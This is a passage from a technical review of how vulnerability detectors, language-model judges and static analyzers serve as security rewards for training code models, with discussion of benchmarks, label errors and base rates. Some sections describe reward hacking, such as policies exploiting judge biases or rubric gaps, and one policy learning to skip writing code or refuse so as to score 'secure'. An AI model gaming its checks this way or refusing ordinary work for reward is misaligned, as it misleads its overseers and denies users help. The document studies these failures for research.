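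How step scores are combined also matters. In a test on SVEN with ten candidates per prompt, the top-ranked candidate was secure 85% of the time when ranked by lowest weighted step score, compared with 62% when ranked by a weighted average. The formula printed for that average lacks the minus sign in the exponent, so it gives the most weight to the safest steps and would score the three-step program above at +0.70.

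Yu and colleagues recommend their model as a reward for reinforcement learning, but tested it only as a detector and a ranker. Le and colleagues later used it as the reward when training policies with GRPO. This is a harder test than ranking a fixed set of 20 candidates, because a policy can adapt to the scorer's mistakes during training.

### Rewarding individual tokens

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SRCode, a method developed mainly for C and C++ that assigns rewards to individual tokens. SRCode first fine-tunes the policy on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, then applies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older alternative to GRPO.

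During PPO, a judge called the teacher reads the prompt and each rollout. The teacher is Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model almost 70 times the size of the largest policy. It lists the tokens that belong to secure implementations, such as a safe function, a required header file or a defensive check. It also looks for vulnerabilities and sets a penalty according to their severity. The reward for each token is

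token reward = base reward + 0.2 if the token is on the list + penalty / L if the program is vulnerable

The base reward comes from a separate reward model. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty, which lies between −0.2 and 0, over all L tokens in the program because a vulnerability usually comes from missing logic or an inadequate check rather than from a single token.

The bonus for listed tokens can far outweigh the penalty for a vulnerability. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, and the teacher lists ten of them but also finds a vulnerability that deserves the maximum penalty. The listed tokens add 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 to the reward, and the penalty subtracts 0.2. The total is 1.8, the same as for a secure program with nine listed tokens, so one more recognizable check offsets a severe vulnerability. PPO compares rewards with predicted ones, so this total doesn't translate directly into updates,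 but the formula clearly favors code with many visible defenses.

The teacher also returns the listed tokens as text, so if it lists a common token such as `NULL`, the formula as written rewards every `NULL` in the program, including those unrelated to security.

Quan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with different parts of the system. The CWEval column shows Func-Sec@1 on C and C++ tasks, and the other two show the share of outputs in which static analysis found no vulnerability, all in percent:

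| Fine-tuning | PPO | Token rewards | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 28.9 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| Yes | No | No | 32.7 | 85.9 | 68.8 |
| No | Yes | No | 26.9 | 84.5 | 65.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 30.8 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 34.6 | 86.7 | 67.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 38.5 | 88.7 | 74.8 |

The main comparison sets SRCode's 38.5% on CWEval against 26.9% for ordinary PPO, but that PPO run had no fine-tuning. With fine-tuning in both runs, token rewards raise the score from 30.8% to 38.5%. The gain of 7.7 points is the same without fine-tuning. All these scores are multiples of 1/52, which suggests that CWEval has 52 tasks and that the gain is four tasks. On the other two benchmarks, the fine-tuned policy gains 4.8 and 8.0 points from token rewards. Results for other policies vary. With the full system, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rose from 25.0% to 32.7%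 on CWEval, while Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gained a single task.

The experiment doesn't show that the gain comes from rewarding individual tokens, because the token rewards also add scores from a 480-billion-parameter teacher model that the ordinary PPO run didn't use. A fair test would have the same teacher score each program as a whole, but the ablation doesn't include such a run.

Quan and colleagues acknowledge that training can only be as good as the teacher's security knowledge, but they don't report checking how often the teacher lists the right tokens or finds real vulnerabilities. The CWEval gain is indirect evidence that the teacher's feedback was useful on balance, because CWEval tests code by running it.

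Quan and colleagues' case study is also ambiguous evidence for their claim that token rewards lead to finer security reasoning. The task is to read an array index from a string and return −1 if the index is invalid. The policy trained with ordinary PPO checks the index correctly but then ends the whole program with `exit`, while SRCode's policy returns −1. Both versions prevent the out-of-bounds read, and the main difference is that only SRCode's follows the instructions.

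### The cost of denser feedback

Denser feedback helps if it identifies the right lines, because the policy can then change the one bad line in a 40-line function and keep the other 39. But each extra score can also be wrong.

On SVEN, about 6% of steps are labeled vulnerable. SecCodePRM finds 56% of these, and 45% of the steps it flags are labeled vulnerable. These figures imply that it wrongly flags roughly 4% of secure steps. If the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one step in about 45% of secure functions with 14 steps, and in nearly all secure programs with 115 steps, the average in PreciseBugs. Errors within one program are probably related, which would lower these shares.

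Weighting risky steps more heavily makes the problem worse, because a wrongly flagged step also gets the largest weight. If the third step in the example above were in fact harmless, the program would still score −0.14.

Some flaws also can't be traced to one line. A missing permission check, for example, is a property of the whole function, so a step scorer can at best penalize the line where the check should already have happened. SRCode avoids this problem by penalizing the whole program, but its negative feedback is then no more precise than an ordinary verdict. Neither paper shows that localized feedback works better than a single score from an equally good judge.

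### Turning a judge's opinion into a number

Most judges assess the program as a whole. The simplest are given the task description and the code, and output yes or no to indicate whether the code contains a vulnerability. With only two possible rewards, all rollouts for a prompt can easily get the same reward, and the policy then learns nothing from that prompt.

A rubric gives finer scores. For the lookup function, it might award one point each for parameterized queries, careful error messages and keeping personal data out of logs. A program that meets two of the three criteria scores 0.67. Finer scores produce fewer ties, but they can turn trivial differences into strong signals. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so four rollouts with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

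*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Consistent bias in a judge's scores is more dangerous than random noise, which slows learning but can't be exploited by the policy. If a judge gives higher scores to long answers, or to answers that include claims of their own quality, the policy can raise its reward by writing those. In code, a comment that the input has already been validated might raise the score.

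A policy can also exploit gaps in the rubric. If the rubric for the lookup function doesn't mention access control, a program that shows any user's data to anyone can get full marks. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a way to find such gaps before training. One language model writes poor answers that score well, another revises the rubric to catch them, and the two steps alternate. In tests on general tasks, policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 settings. The method still depends on a judge to confirm that the answers are poor.

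A judge can also compare two programs and choose the more secure one. Direct preference optimization can use these choices as they are. GRPO requires a score for each rollout, such as the share of comparisons it wins. Comparing all pairs among eight rollouts takes 28 calls, and the results may be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

### Security as one criterion among five

Training a reward model on such comparisons avoids both problems, because the model then scores each program separately. The usual training method, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that

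probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, A's predicted chance of winning is 73%. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that a program is secure. GRPO can use such scores because it compares rollouts for the same prompt.

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trained a family of these models to score code for correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security, with an instruction specifying which criterion to apply. The training data contain more than 350,000 pairs of programs, many of them from GitHub commits that changed one file for one purpose. If a commit fixed a vulnerability, the version after the commit is the preferred one.

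Their benchmark has 991 security pairs. These are the shares in which each model scored the more secure program higher, in percent:

| Model | Parameters | Security accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM | 32B | 94.55 |
| Themis-RM | 14B | 95.36 |
| Themis-RM | 0.6B | 87.69 |
| Athene-RM, the best earlier model | 70B | 78.30 |
| R3-Qwen3, a judge that follows a rubric | 14B | 30.17 |

The rubric judge probably scores below the 50% expected by chance because it often gives both programs the same score, which counts as an error. Paul and colleagues blame the coarse scores that such judges write out as text. A scale with only a few levels is a poor fit for security fixes, which may change only one line.

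Also training on the other criteria improved accuracy on security. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 87.32% when trained only on security pairs and 93.34% when trained on all five criteria. Accuracy fell to 91.42% when the instruction listed all the criteria instead of only security.

These numbers are impressive, but the task is easier than detection. The model only has to rank two versions of the same code, with security given as the issue. More than three quarters of the pairs also come from the same kind of commits as the training data, though from other repositories and later dates. Preferring whichever version has more checks might rank many of these pairs correctly. During training, by contrast, all eight rollouts may be vulnerable, or all may be secure.

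Paul and colleagues tested how well Themis ranks 40 solutions to a programming problem and how well it resists code written to fool a judge, but they did not train a policy with it. The 32B model chose correctly in 81% to 83% of the adversarial pairs. Both tests concern whether code works, so they provide little evidence about whether Themis resists code that only looks secure.

### Which training runs used a judge

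Many descriptions of secure-code training include judges, but often for jobs other than finding vulnerabilities, as in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge. Five university teams built safe coding assistants, and five others attacked them (*Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, 2025). The defenders started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. *AlquistCoder* (2025), a paper by one of the defending teams, reports that they could use static analysis in training but not in the finished assistant.

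Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, did so with GRPO. Peng, Zhao and colleagues, in *SECURELION*, used only supervised fine-tuning. The table compares the Nova entries with other training runs:

| System | Training method | Source of the security verdict | Other uses of a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCode | PPO | Judge | None |
| SecCoderX | GRPO | Trained detector | None |
| PurpCode | GRPO | Static analyzer (CodeGuru) | Detects help with attacks and needless refusals |
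| SecureCodeRL | PPO | Static analyzer (Bandit) | None |
| REAL, whose setup Le and colleagues reused | Reinforcement learning | Static analyzer | None |
| SecureLion | Fine-tuning, no reward | Static analyzer (CodeGuru), to filter training data | Checks that a repair preserves function |

Of these systems, only SRCode rewards the policy based on whether a language-model judge considers its code vulnerable. *AlquistCoder* uses fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, mostly on synthetic data written to follow a set of principles. *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable* (2025) reports that this standard sequence struggled to produce secure outputs.

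PurpCode shows that an analyzer's verdict needs safeguards too. With a simple reward of 0 or 1, the policy learned to answer without code, which always counted as "secure". Liu and colleagues then gave the full reward only to answers that contained secure code, and 0.8 to refusals. On security prompts alone, refusing still has a higher expected reward whenever the policy's code would pass the analyzer less than 80% of the time. Other prompts in the training mix counteract this because their rewards favor working code and helpful answers.

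PurpCode also weakens one of Wu and colleagues' arguments against static analyzers, that they are too slow for reinforcement learning. CodeGuru is slow to start, so Liu and colleagues sent it many programs at once as one project, and it checked thousands of them in under a minute.

Batching may reduce the number of vulnerabilities CodeGuru finds, however. When Peng, Zhao and colleagues used it to scan 48,441 Python files, it found 2,120 vulnerabilities with each file packed separately, but only 668 with the same files in one archive. PurpCode's batches were much smaller, so the loss there may be smaller or absent.

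CodeGuru's verdict can also depend on an irrelevant line of code. It flags code that opens an image without making sure to close it, but only if the line importing the image library is present. SecureLion's training data therefore contained the same flaw labeled "vulnerable" with the import and "safe" without it. Peng, Zhao and colleagues concluded that scoring higher by CodeGuru's standard would require verdicts from a better source than CodeGuru.

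## How well do vulnerability detectors work on realistic, deduplicated data?

Trained detectors' scores fell sharply when four research teams built more realistic tests between 2020 and 2024. By 2020, papers had reported accuracies of up to 95%, and the detectors looked much better at judging code than static analyzers such as CodeGuru. But many of the tests behind those results shared code with the training data, or contained a far higher share of vulnerable functions than real software does.

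### Copies shared between training and test sets

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset built from security fixes in the Chromium browser and Debian's Linux kernel. The dataset labels the old version of each changed function as vulnerable, and the fixed version and all unchanged functions as secure. About 9% of its 18,169 functions are vulnerable.

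They then tested four detectors. VulDeePecker and SySeVR read short excerpts around risky operations. A classifier by Russell and colleagues reads the whole function as a sequence of tokens, and Devign reads a graph of its syntax and data flow. The table gives F1 in percent:

| Detector | Originally reported | Chromium and Debian, as first trained | Chromium and Debian, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
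| VulDeePecker | 85.4 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| SySeVR | 85.2 | 10.4 | 30.3 |
| Russell and colleagues | 84.0 | 11.2 | 15.2 |
| Devign | 73.3 | 16.7 | 29.9 |

Across all their tests, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues found that F1 averaged about 73% below the reported score when the detectors were not retrained and 54% below it when they were.

One cause was duplicated data. VulDeePecker cuts a function into excerpts and replaces most names with placeholders such as `VAR1` and `FUNC1`. Excerpts that differ only in those names become identical, and the same excerpt can be extracted from several starting points. In VulDeePecker's original data, 67% of the samples were duplicates. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the detector can classify the test copy correctly by memorization. Only 0.6% of the Chromium and Debian functions were duplicates, but VulDeePecker's processing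 raised this to 26%.

Some of the older data was also artificial. VulDeePecker and SySeVR trained partly on SARD, a US government collection that includes programs written to demonstrate known flaws. The revised version of *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 influential papers, reports that SARD samples have the word "bad" in their variable names. A detector could use those names to flag vulnerable samples without understanding the code.

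### Projects unseen in training

A detector can also learn the habits of particular projects. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *DIVERSEVUL*, using a new dataset of 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 secure C and C++ functions merged with five older datasets. They trained 11 types of model on all but 95 of the projects, then tested them on those 95. F1 was about 49% on projects the models had seen and 9.4% on unseen ones.

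The rates for one model, CodeT5 Small, show that this was a real loss of discrimination. The random split mixes functions from all projects. Class weights make mistakes on vulnerable functions count for more during training. All figures are in percent, except the net score, which is in points:

| Test | Class weights | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
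| Random split | No | 42.2 | 3.9 | 38 | 45.1 |
| Unseen projects | No | 7.2 | 1.8 | 5 | 9.4 |
| Random split | Yes | 61.3 | 8.0 | 53 | 48.3 |
| Unseen projects | Yes | 17.5 | 3.2 | 14 | 17.2 |

The net score also fell on the unseen projects, from 38 points to 5. Vulnerable functions were rarer in those projects, which lowers F1 but not the net score, so it doesn't explain this drop. Class weights recovered some of the loss. Chen and colleagues also tried drawing training examples equally from every project, which didn't help. They suspect the models had learned coding patterns specific to the training projects, but they did not establish the cause.

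This test is the closest to using a detector as a security reward, because a policy's rollouts don't come from the projects in the detector's training data and differ in style from old C libraries.

More training examples of a weakness didn't reliably improve detection either. In the random split, use-after-free errors (CWE-416), in which a program uses memory it has already released, made up 5.5% of the training examples, but a larger model, CodeT5 Base, found only 18% of those in the test set. It found 33% of SQL injections, which made up 0.3% of the training examples, though the test set contained only nine SQL injections.

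### PrimeVul: deduplication and a split by date

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, looked for duplicate functions in the datasets that most detectors used. In BigVul, a popular collection of C and C++ code, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training set. The figure was 18.9% for CVEfixes and 3.3% for DiverseVul, whose creators had already removed duplicates.

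The remaining copies in DiverseVul differed mainly in their spacing. Its creators had computed an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of a text, for each function and kept one function per hash. But `if(n>max)` and `if (n > max)` have different hashes. For their own dataset, PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues therefore did the following:

1. They merged BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul.
2. They removed all spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function before hashing it.
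3. They discarded a function if its hash was the same before and after the security fix, because only its formatting had changed.
4. They kept one copy of each remaining hash across the whole collection.

This removes exact copies but not near-copies, since renaming a single variable changes the hash.

Ding and colleagues also split the functions by commit date instead of using the usual random split. They put the oldest 80% in the training set, the next 10% in the validation set and the newest 10% in the test set, and kept all functions from one commit together. A random split can put a fixed function in the training set and its older, vulnerable version in the test set. It can also separate functions that one commit repaired in the same way, so the detector sees some of the repairs before the test. The test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 secure functions, so 2.7% are vulnerable.

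They trained and tested five models, including StarCoder2, an open code model with 7 billion parameters. F1 is in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | StarCoder2 | Range for all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26 | 62.88–68.26 |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09 | 1.91–5.82 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05 | 18.05–21.43 |

The drop from 68% to 3% is the best-known result, but the model was trained on BigVul, whose labels are older and less accurate. Comparing 68% with 18% is fairer because each model was tested on the dataset it was trained on. The best model on PrimeVul was UniXcoder, which has only 125 million parameters.

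StarCoder2's accuracy on PrimeVul was 97.02%, slightly below the 97.32% that a detector would get by never flagging anything. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged about 85 of the 695 vulnerable functions (12%) and 160 of the 25,216 secure ones (0.6%). Its net score, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is therefore about 12 points.

Copied functions can't explain most of the drop, because memorizing every one in BigVul would add at most 13 points to the detection rate. PrimeVul's lower share of vulnerable functions explains some of it. If StarCoder2's precision and detection rate on BigVul were both 68%, reducing the share of vulnerable functions from BigVul's 5.7% to PrimeVul's 2.7% would lower F1 to about 57%. The rest probably comes from the split by date, near-copies and PrimeVul's stricter labels. Ding and colleagues did not test these factors separately, but Ristea and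 colleagues cite experiments with another dataset, VulEval, in which detectors did worse on a split by date than on a random one.

### Class balance and base rates

Of the 87 papers in Ristea and colleagues' survey, 27 used the Devign dataset, more than used any other. About 45% of its functions are vulnerable. This balance is convenient for training, but it makes a detector's flags look far more reliable than they would be in practice.

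Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and 3% of functions are vulnerable. Out of 1,000 functions, the detector flags 24 of the 30 vulnerable ones and 194 of the 970 secure ones, so 24 of its 218 flags (11%) are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 2.5%.

The same detector gives very different results as the share of vulnerable code changes:

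| Share vulnerable | Flags that are right | Cleared functions that are secure |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 89% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% | 97% |
| 3% | 11% | 99% |
| 0.12% | 0.5% | over 99.9% |

Its net score is 60 points in every row.

The last row is close to the conditions of scanning a whole codebase. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, built such a test, Real-Vul, from the ten projects with the most vulnerabilities in BigVul. They put the earliest 80% of the fixed vulnerabilities in the training set and the rest in the test set. They took the other functions from complete snapshots of each project instead of only the files that a security fix had touched. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, which they call "uncertain" because some may contain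 unreported vulnerabilities.

They first reproduced four detectors on their original kind of data and then tested them on Real-Vul, with these results in percent:

| Detector | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 87 → 1 | 98 → 87 | 93 → 2 |
| LineVul | 96 → 1 | 84 → 90 | 90 → 2 |
| ReVeal | 29 → 10 | 59 → 80 | 38 → 17 |
| IVDetect | 39 → 2 | 63 → 84 | 24 → 2 |

LineVul had the largest drop in precision, 95 points, and DeepWukong the largest in F1, 91 points. DeepWukong's starting score came from SARD, where some of the code is artificial. The researchers retrained it on BigVul, which contains real code, before the second test, so its drop also reflects the change in data.

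The rarity of vulnerable functions in Real-Vul explains much of LineVul's drop in precision, but not all of it. If 6% of the functions in its original test were vulnerable, its false-alarm rate there was about 0.2%. Had that rate held on Real-Vul, its precision would have been about 33%. Its actual precision was 1% because the false-alarm rate rose to about 11%.

Retraining on Real-Vul gave mixed results. When the training set kept the natural ratio of vulnerable to other functions, DeepWukong and LineVul were 99% accurate but detected 0% of the vulnerable functions. When the training set had equal numbers of each, LineVul's F1 rose to 20% and ReVeal's to 36%, while DeepWukong's stayed at 2%.

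Some of the Real-Vul figures contradict each other. LineVul's detection rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 11% imply an AUC of at least 80%, but the paper gives 58%. (AUC measures how well a detector ranks vulnerable functions above secure ones, and guessing scores 50%.) IVDetect's original F1 should be 48%, not 24%, if its precision and detection rate are right. The results are good evidence that most flags are wrong when these detectors scan whole projects, but weaker evidence about how well the detectors separate vulnerable functions from secure ones.

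### Base rates when the policy writes the code

In reinforcement learning, the policy determines what share of the code is vulnerable, whereas a security team scanning an existing project can't choose that share.

The share of vulnerable programs can be high when training starts. Before SecCoderX's training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote insecure solutions to about 66% of CWEval's tasks. At that share, 89% of the example detector's flags are correct, so the false alarms that make it useless for scanning a codebase aren't yet a problem. Missed vulnerabilities matter more, because a third of the programs the detector clears, and therefore rewards, are vulnerable. If training lowers the share to 10%, false alarms become the bigger problem, because nearly all the rewarded programs are secure, but so are more than two thirds of the flagged ones.

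GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt, so the share of vulnerable rollouts within each group also matters. If all eight rollouts for a prompt are secure, every flag is a false alarm. If the example detector's errors are independent, it flags at least one of the eight in 83% of such groups, and training then favors some secure programs over others because of these false alarms.

Low precision on PrimeVul or Real-Vul alone is therefore not a reason to reject a detector as a reward. With a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward for secure programs exceeds that for vulnerable ones by exactly the net score, whatever share of the programs is vulnerable. StarCoder2's net score of 12 points on PrimeVul and CodeT5 Small's 5 to 14 points on unseen projects are more worrying.

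StarCoder2 was trained on data in which only 3% of functions were vulnerable, and it flagged less than 1% of the PrimeVul test set. If a detector that flags so little were used as a reward, all the rollouts in most groups would get the same reward. Lowering the threshold for flagging would produce more flags, but also more false alarms.

### Reproductions and newer detectors up to late 2026

Many recent detectors are language models that receive extra information about known vulnerabilities. A retrieval-augmented detector searches a database for similar code or relevant descriptions and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, September 2026) examined 31 studies of retrieval-augmented detectors. Only six of the studies had published enough code and data for others to run their detectors.

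Kaniewski and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of four systems using open models. Llama-VD and Vul-RAG came close to their published scores, but SVD-Bench did not for Python and Java. LLM4Vuln depended on a commercial model that they had to replace. They then tested five systems on PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, using up to 22 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The best combination of system and model judged both functions correctly in 22% of pairs, about the same as random guessing. They did not test the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

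Llama-VD's reproduced F1 of 66% on PrimeVul and StarCoder2's 18% come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. Llama-VD's accuracy of 67%, precision of 68% and detection rate of 64% imply that about half of its test functions were vulnerable and that its false-alarm rate was about 30%. At the same detection and false-alarm rates on the full test set, where 2.7% of functions are vulnerable, its precision would be about 6% and its F1 about 10%, lower than StarCoder2's.

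The net score is more favorable, at about 34 points for Llama-VD and 12 for StarCoder2. Part of that gap comes from StarCoder2's high threshold, and the secure functions in the two tests may not be equally difficult. Llama-VD's base model may also have been trained on some of the test code. Ristea and colleagues warn that language models probably train on public test sets, and PrimeVul's split by date can't prevent this in models released after PrimeVul.

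Other recent results also need careful interpretation. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) keeps PrimeVul's original split but uses only 526 of its 25,911 test functions. Label errors add uncertainty too. *VulValidate* (2026) corrected labels in BigVul and DiverseVul, which changed the scores of all five detectors tested.

Accuracy has improved somewhat. ReVeal, a detector by Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, combined a code graph with rebalanced training data and reached an F1 of 41% on Chromium and Debian, against 30% for the best older detector. Chen and colleagues found that models did better if their pretraining included code-specific tasks, such as predicting variable names. With all the training data, the best such model reached an F1 of 47% on the random split, compared with 30% for ReVeal.

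Correcting for the imbalance between vulnerable and safe code helps detectors only to a limited extent. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies on nine datasets and found that different ones worked better for precision, detection rate and F1. On PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues raised F1 slightly with class weights, but the model still missed about 90% of vulnerabilities at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

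Test methods have improved more clearly than detector accuracy. PrimeVul gives researchers a fixed split by date without exact copies, and some now keep its natural share of vulnerable functions, which is 3.0% in *Focus on What Matters* (2026). Ristea and colleagues found no significant upward trend over the years in F1 scores reported on the three most popular older datasets, but even that comparison is uncertain because papers split and clean the data differently.

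## How reliable are the labels that detectors learn from?

Splitting data by date and removing duplicates makes a test fairer, but the labels also have to be right. When researchers rechecked samples by hand, they rejected 20% to 76% of the "vulnerable" labels in the most popular datasets, depending on the dataset and who checked it. Detectors learn from these labels, so the errors can carry over into a security reward.

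### How a security fix becomes a label

Labeling hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would take too long, so most datasets derive their labels from security fixes. Researchers collect vulnerability reports and find the commit (a recorded set of code changes) that fixed each one. Chen and colleagues followed the usual rule when they built DiverseVul. They labeled the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable. They labeled the new version as secure, along with every unchanged function in the same files.

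This rule assumes that a security fix changes only vulnerable functions. Suppose a programmer repairs the SQL lookup function in a commit that changes three functions:

| Function | Change | Label of the old version | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_user` | Uses a placeholder and returns one row instead of a list | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| `show_profile` | Reads `user` instead of `users[0]` | Vulnerable | Secure |
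| `format_date` | Renames the variable `d` to `date` | Vulnerable | Secure |

The rule mislabels the old versions of `show_profile` and `format_date`. The new versions of both functions enter the dataset labeled secure. The detector therefore trains on two copies of `format_date` that differ only in a variable name but have opposite labels, and it can fit both only by treating the name `d` as evidence of a vulnerability.

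Real commits can mix security fixes with other changes. *VulValidate* describes a fix to the compression library zstd that changes four functions, all of which BigVul labels vulnerable. One change adds a missing check on the size of a buffer, and the other three only add debugging messages.

The "secure" labels are uncertain too, because they usually mean only that nobody has reported a flaw. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found that some BigVul functions had both labels: "secure" because one fix did not change them, and "vulnerable" because a later fix did. Across BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, *VulValidate* counts 25,807 distinct functions with a "vulnerable" label. About 10% of them also appear with a "secure" label, usually in another of the three datasets.

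### What the manual audits found

Croft and colleagues checked 70 vulnerable functions from each dataset. Chen and colleagues checked 50 from DiverseVul and another 50 from BigVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul combined. Ding and colleagues checked 50 per dataset, and three annotators voted on each function in every dataset except SVEN. The largest manual audit, by Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, covered 100 functions from each of three datasets and took more than 150 hours. The table shows the share of "vulnerable" labels that each team judged correct, in percent:

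| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80 | – | 24 | 47 |
| BigVul | 54 | 25 | – | 39 |
| DiverseVul | – | 60 | – | 65 |
| CVEfixes | – | 52 | – | – |
| CrossVul | – | 48 | – | – |
| D2A | 29 | – | – | – |
| SVEN | – | – | 94 | – |

D2A has the least reliable labels in Croft and colleagues' audit. Its labels come from static analyzer warnings that disappeared after a commit, and most of those warnings were false. SVEN, which researchers labeled by hand, has the most reliable labels but only 803 vulnerable functions.

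The teams disagree about Devign and BigVul partly because they used different definitions. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the function was relevant to the reported flaw, and they also accepted unclear cases. Under that rule, a function that merely calls a vulnerable one, such as `show_profile`, could pass. The other teams counted such callers as secure. Chen and colleagues also rejected a label if the flaw was spread over several functions and could not be recognized from one of them.

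The samples are also small. The percentages Chen and colleagues report for BigVul imply that they checked only about 32 of its functions, so the often-repeated figure of 25% label accuracy means that about eight labels were correct.

Risse and colleagues sorted the false labels by cause. In BigVul, 48% came from changes that a fix made necessary elsewhere, like the one to `show_profile`. Another 31% came from unrelated edits, and 21% from commits that fixed no vulnerability. In Devign, whose creators searched commit messages for security keywords, commits that fixed no vulnerability caused 54% of the false labels.

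Croft and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect a detector. They trained LineVul on the original labels and ran it on the functions they had audited. All of these were originally labeled vulnerable, so LineVul's precision by those labels was 100%. With the corrected labels, precision fell to 71% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 20% on D2A, slightly below the share of audited functions that were really vulnerable (80%, 54% and 29%). LineVul therefore flagged the mislabeled functions at least as readily as the vulnerable ones. The samples are too small to show that it did worse than chance, but it had clearly learned the labeling errors too.

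### PrimeVul's two labeling rules

Ding and colleagues replaced the usual rule with two narrower ones when they built PrimeVul:

- **One function:** a function is vulnerable if it is the only function that a security fix changed.
- **NVD description:** a function is vulnerable if the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) names it in its description of the flaw. It also counts if the description names its file and the fix changed no other function there.

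A function needs to meet only one of the rules. Its fixed version and the functions that the commit left alone count as secure.

The one-function rule would discard the example commit because it changes three functions. The NVD rule would keep `find_user` if the database entry named it, but the other two changed functions would get no label. If the entry named only a file that contained all three functions, PrimeVul would exclude the whole commit.

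The rules discard many functions. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions, while DiverseVul, one of its four sources, has 18,945. In samples of 50, the one-function rule was right 86% of the time and the NVD rule 92%, both clearly better than the usual rule. The margin of error at that sample size is about ten points, so the difference between the two may be due to chance.

When a flaw's repair changes several functions, PrimeVul keeps the flaw only if the NVD mentions one of those functions or its file. A detector that learns from PrimeVul is therefore trained mostly on flaws with small, local repairs.

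### Functions that are vulnerable only in context

Risse and colleagues found a more basic problem that better rules can't fix. Of the 300 functions they audited, 151 were actually vulnerable, but a reader couldn't recognize the flaw in any of them from the function alone.

One example is a TensorFlow function that divides by an argument called `num_splits`. The program crashes if a caller passes zero, but the function is harmless if every caller checks for zero first, and the function's code alone isn't enough to tell which is the case. Between 40% and 47% of the flaws in each dataset depended on arguments in this way. Another 43% to 52% depended on what some other function does.

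A function labeled secure could also be vulnerable in a different program. For each of 90 functions labeled secure, Risse and colleagues tried to invent a reasonable program in which it would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82.

The SQL lookup function has the same problem. It is open to injection if the name comes from a web form, but not if every caller picks the name from a fixed list. Two projects could contain identical copies of the function that need opposite labels, so a detector that is given only the function will get one of them wrong.

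Word counts may explain much of detectors' high scores on some of these datasets. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurred in a function. Its F1 was 86% on BigVul, compared with 96% for the best published detector, and 62% on Devign, compared with 68%. On DiverseVul its F1 was only 11%, compared with 48%, so word counts can't explain the results there.

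The argument shows that a detector cannot be certain from the function alone, but it can still make useful guesses. For example, it can learn that joining a caller's text into an SQL command is dangerous in most programs. The audited functions are mostly C code, and Risse and colleagues caution that other languages may differ. A Python function that both reads a web request and builds the SQL query from it contains the whole flaw.

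Some newer detectors try to take the missing context into account:

- *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) accepts the objection and gives up on yes-or-no verdicts. Its system lists potential vulnerabilities, each of which depends on the surrounding code.
- *VULPO* (2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel, in which a function uses a result without checking that it exists. Qwen3-4B consistently called the code safe when it saw only that function. Adding the code of the function it calls, which can return nothing, makes the flaw recognizable.
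- *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that simply adding surrounding code to the input does not solve the problem.
- *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) describes mixed results on a benchmark called JITVUL. Agents that looked up callers and called functions did better on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, but plain models often had a higher F1.

For a security reward, a convention could partly make up for the missing context. A rollout usually has no callers yet, so a detector could assume that any argument may come from an attacker. But the training labels don't follow that convention. They reflect how each function was used in its own project, where a function with no checks may count as secure because its callers did the checking.

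### Labels from language models and from execution

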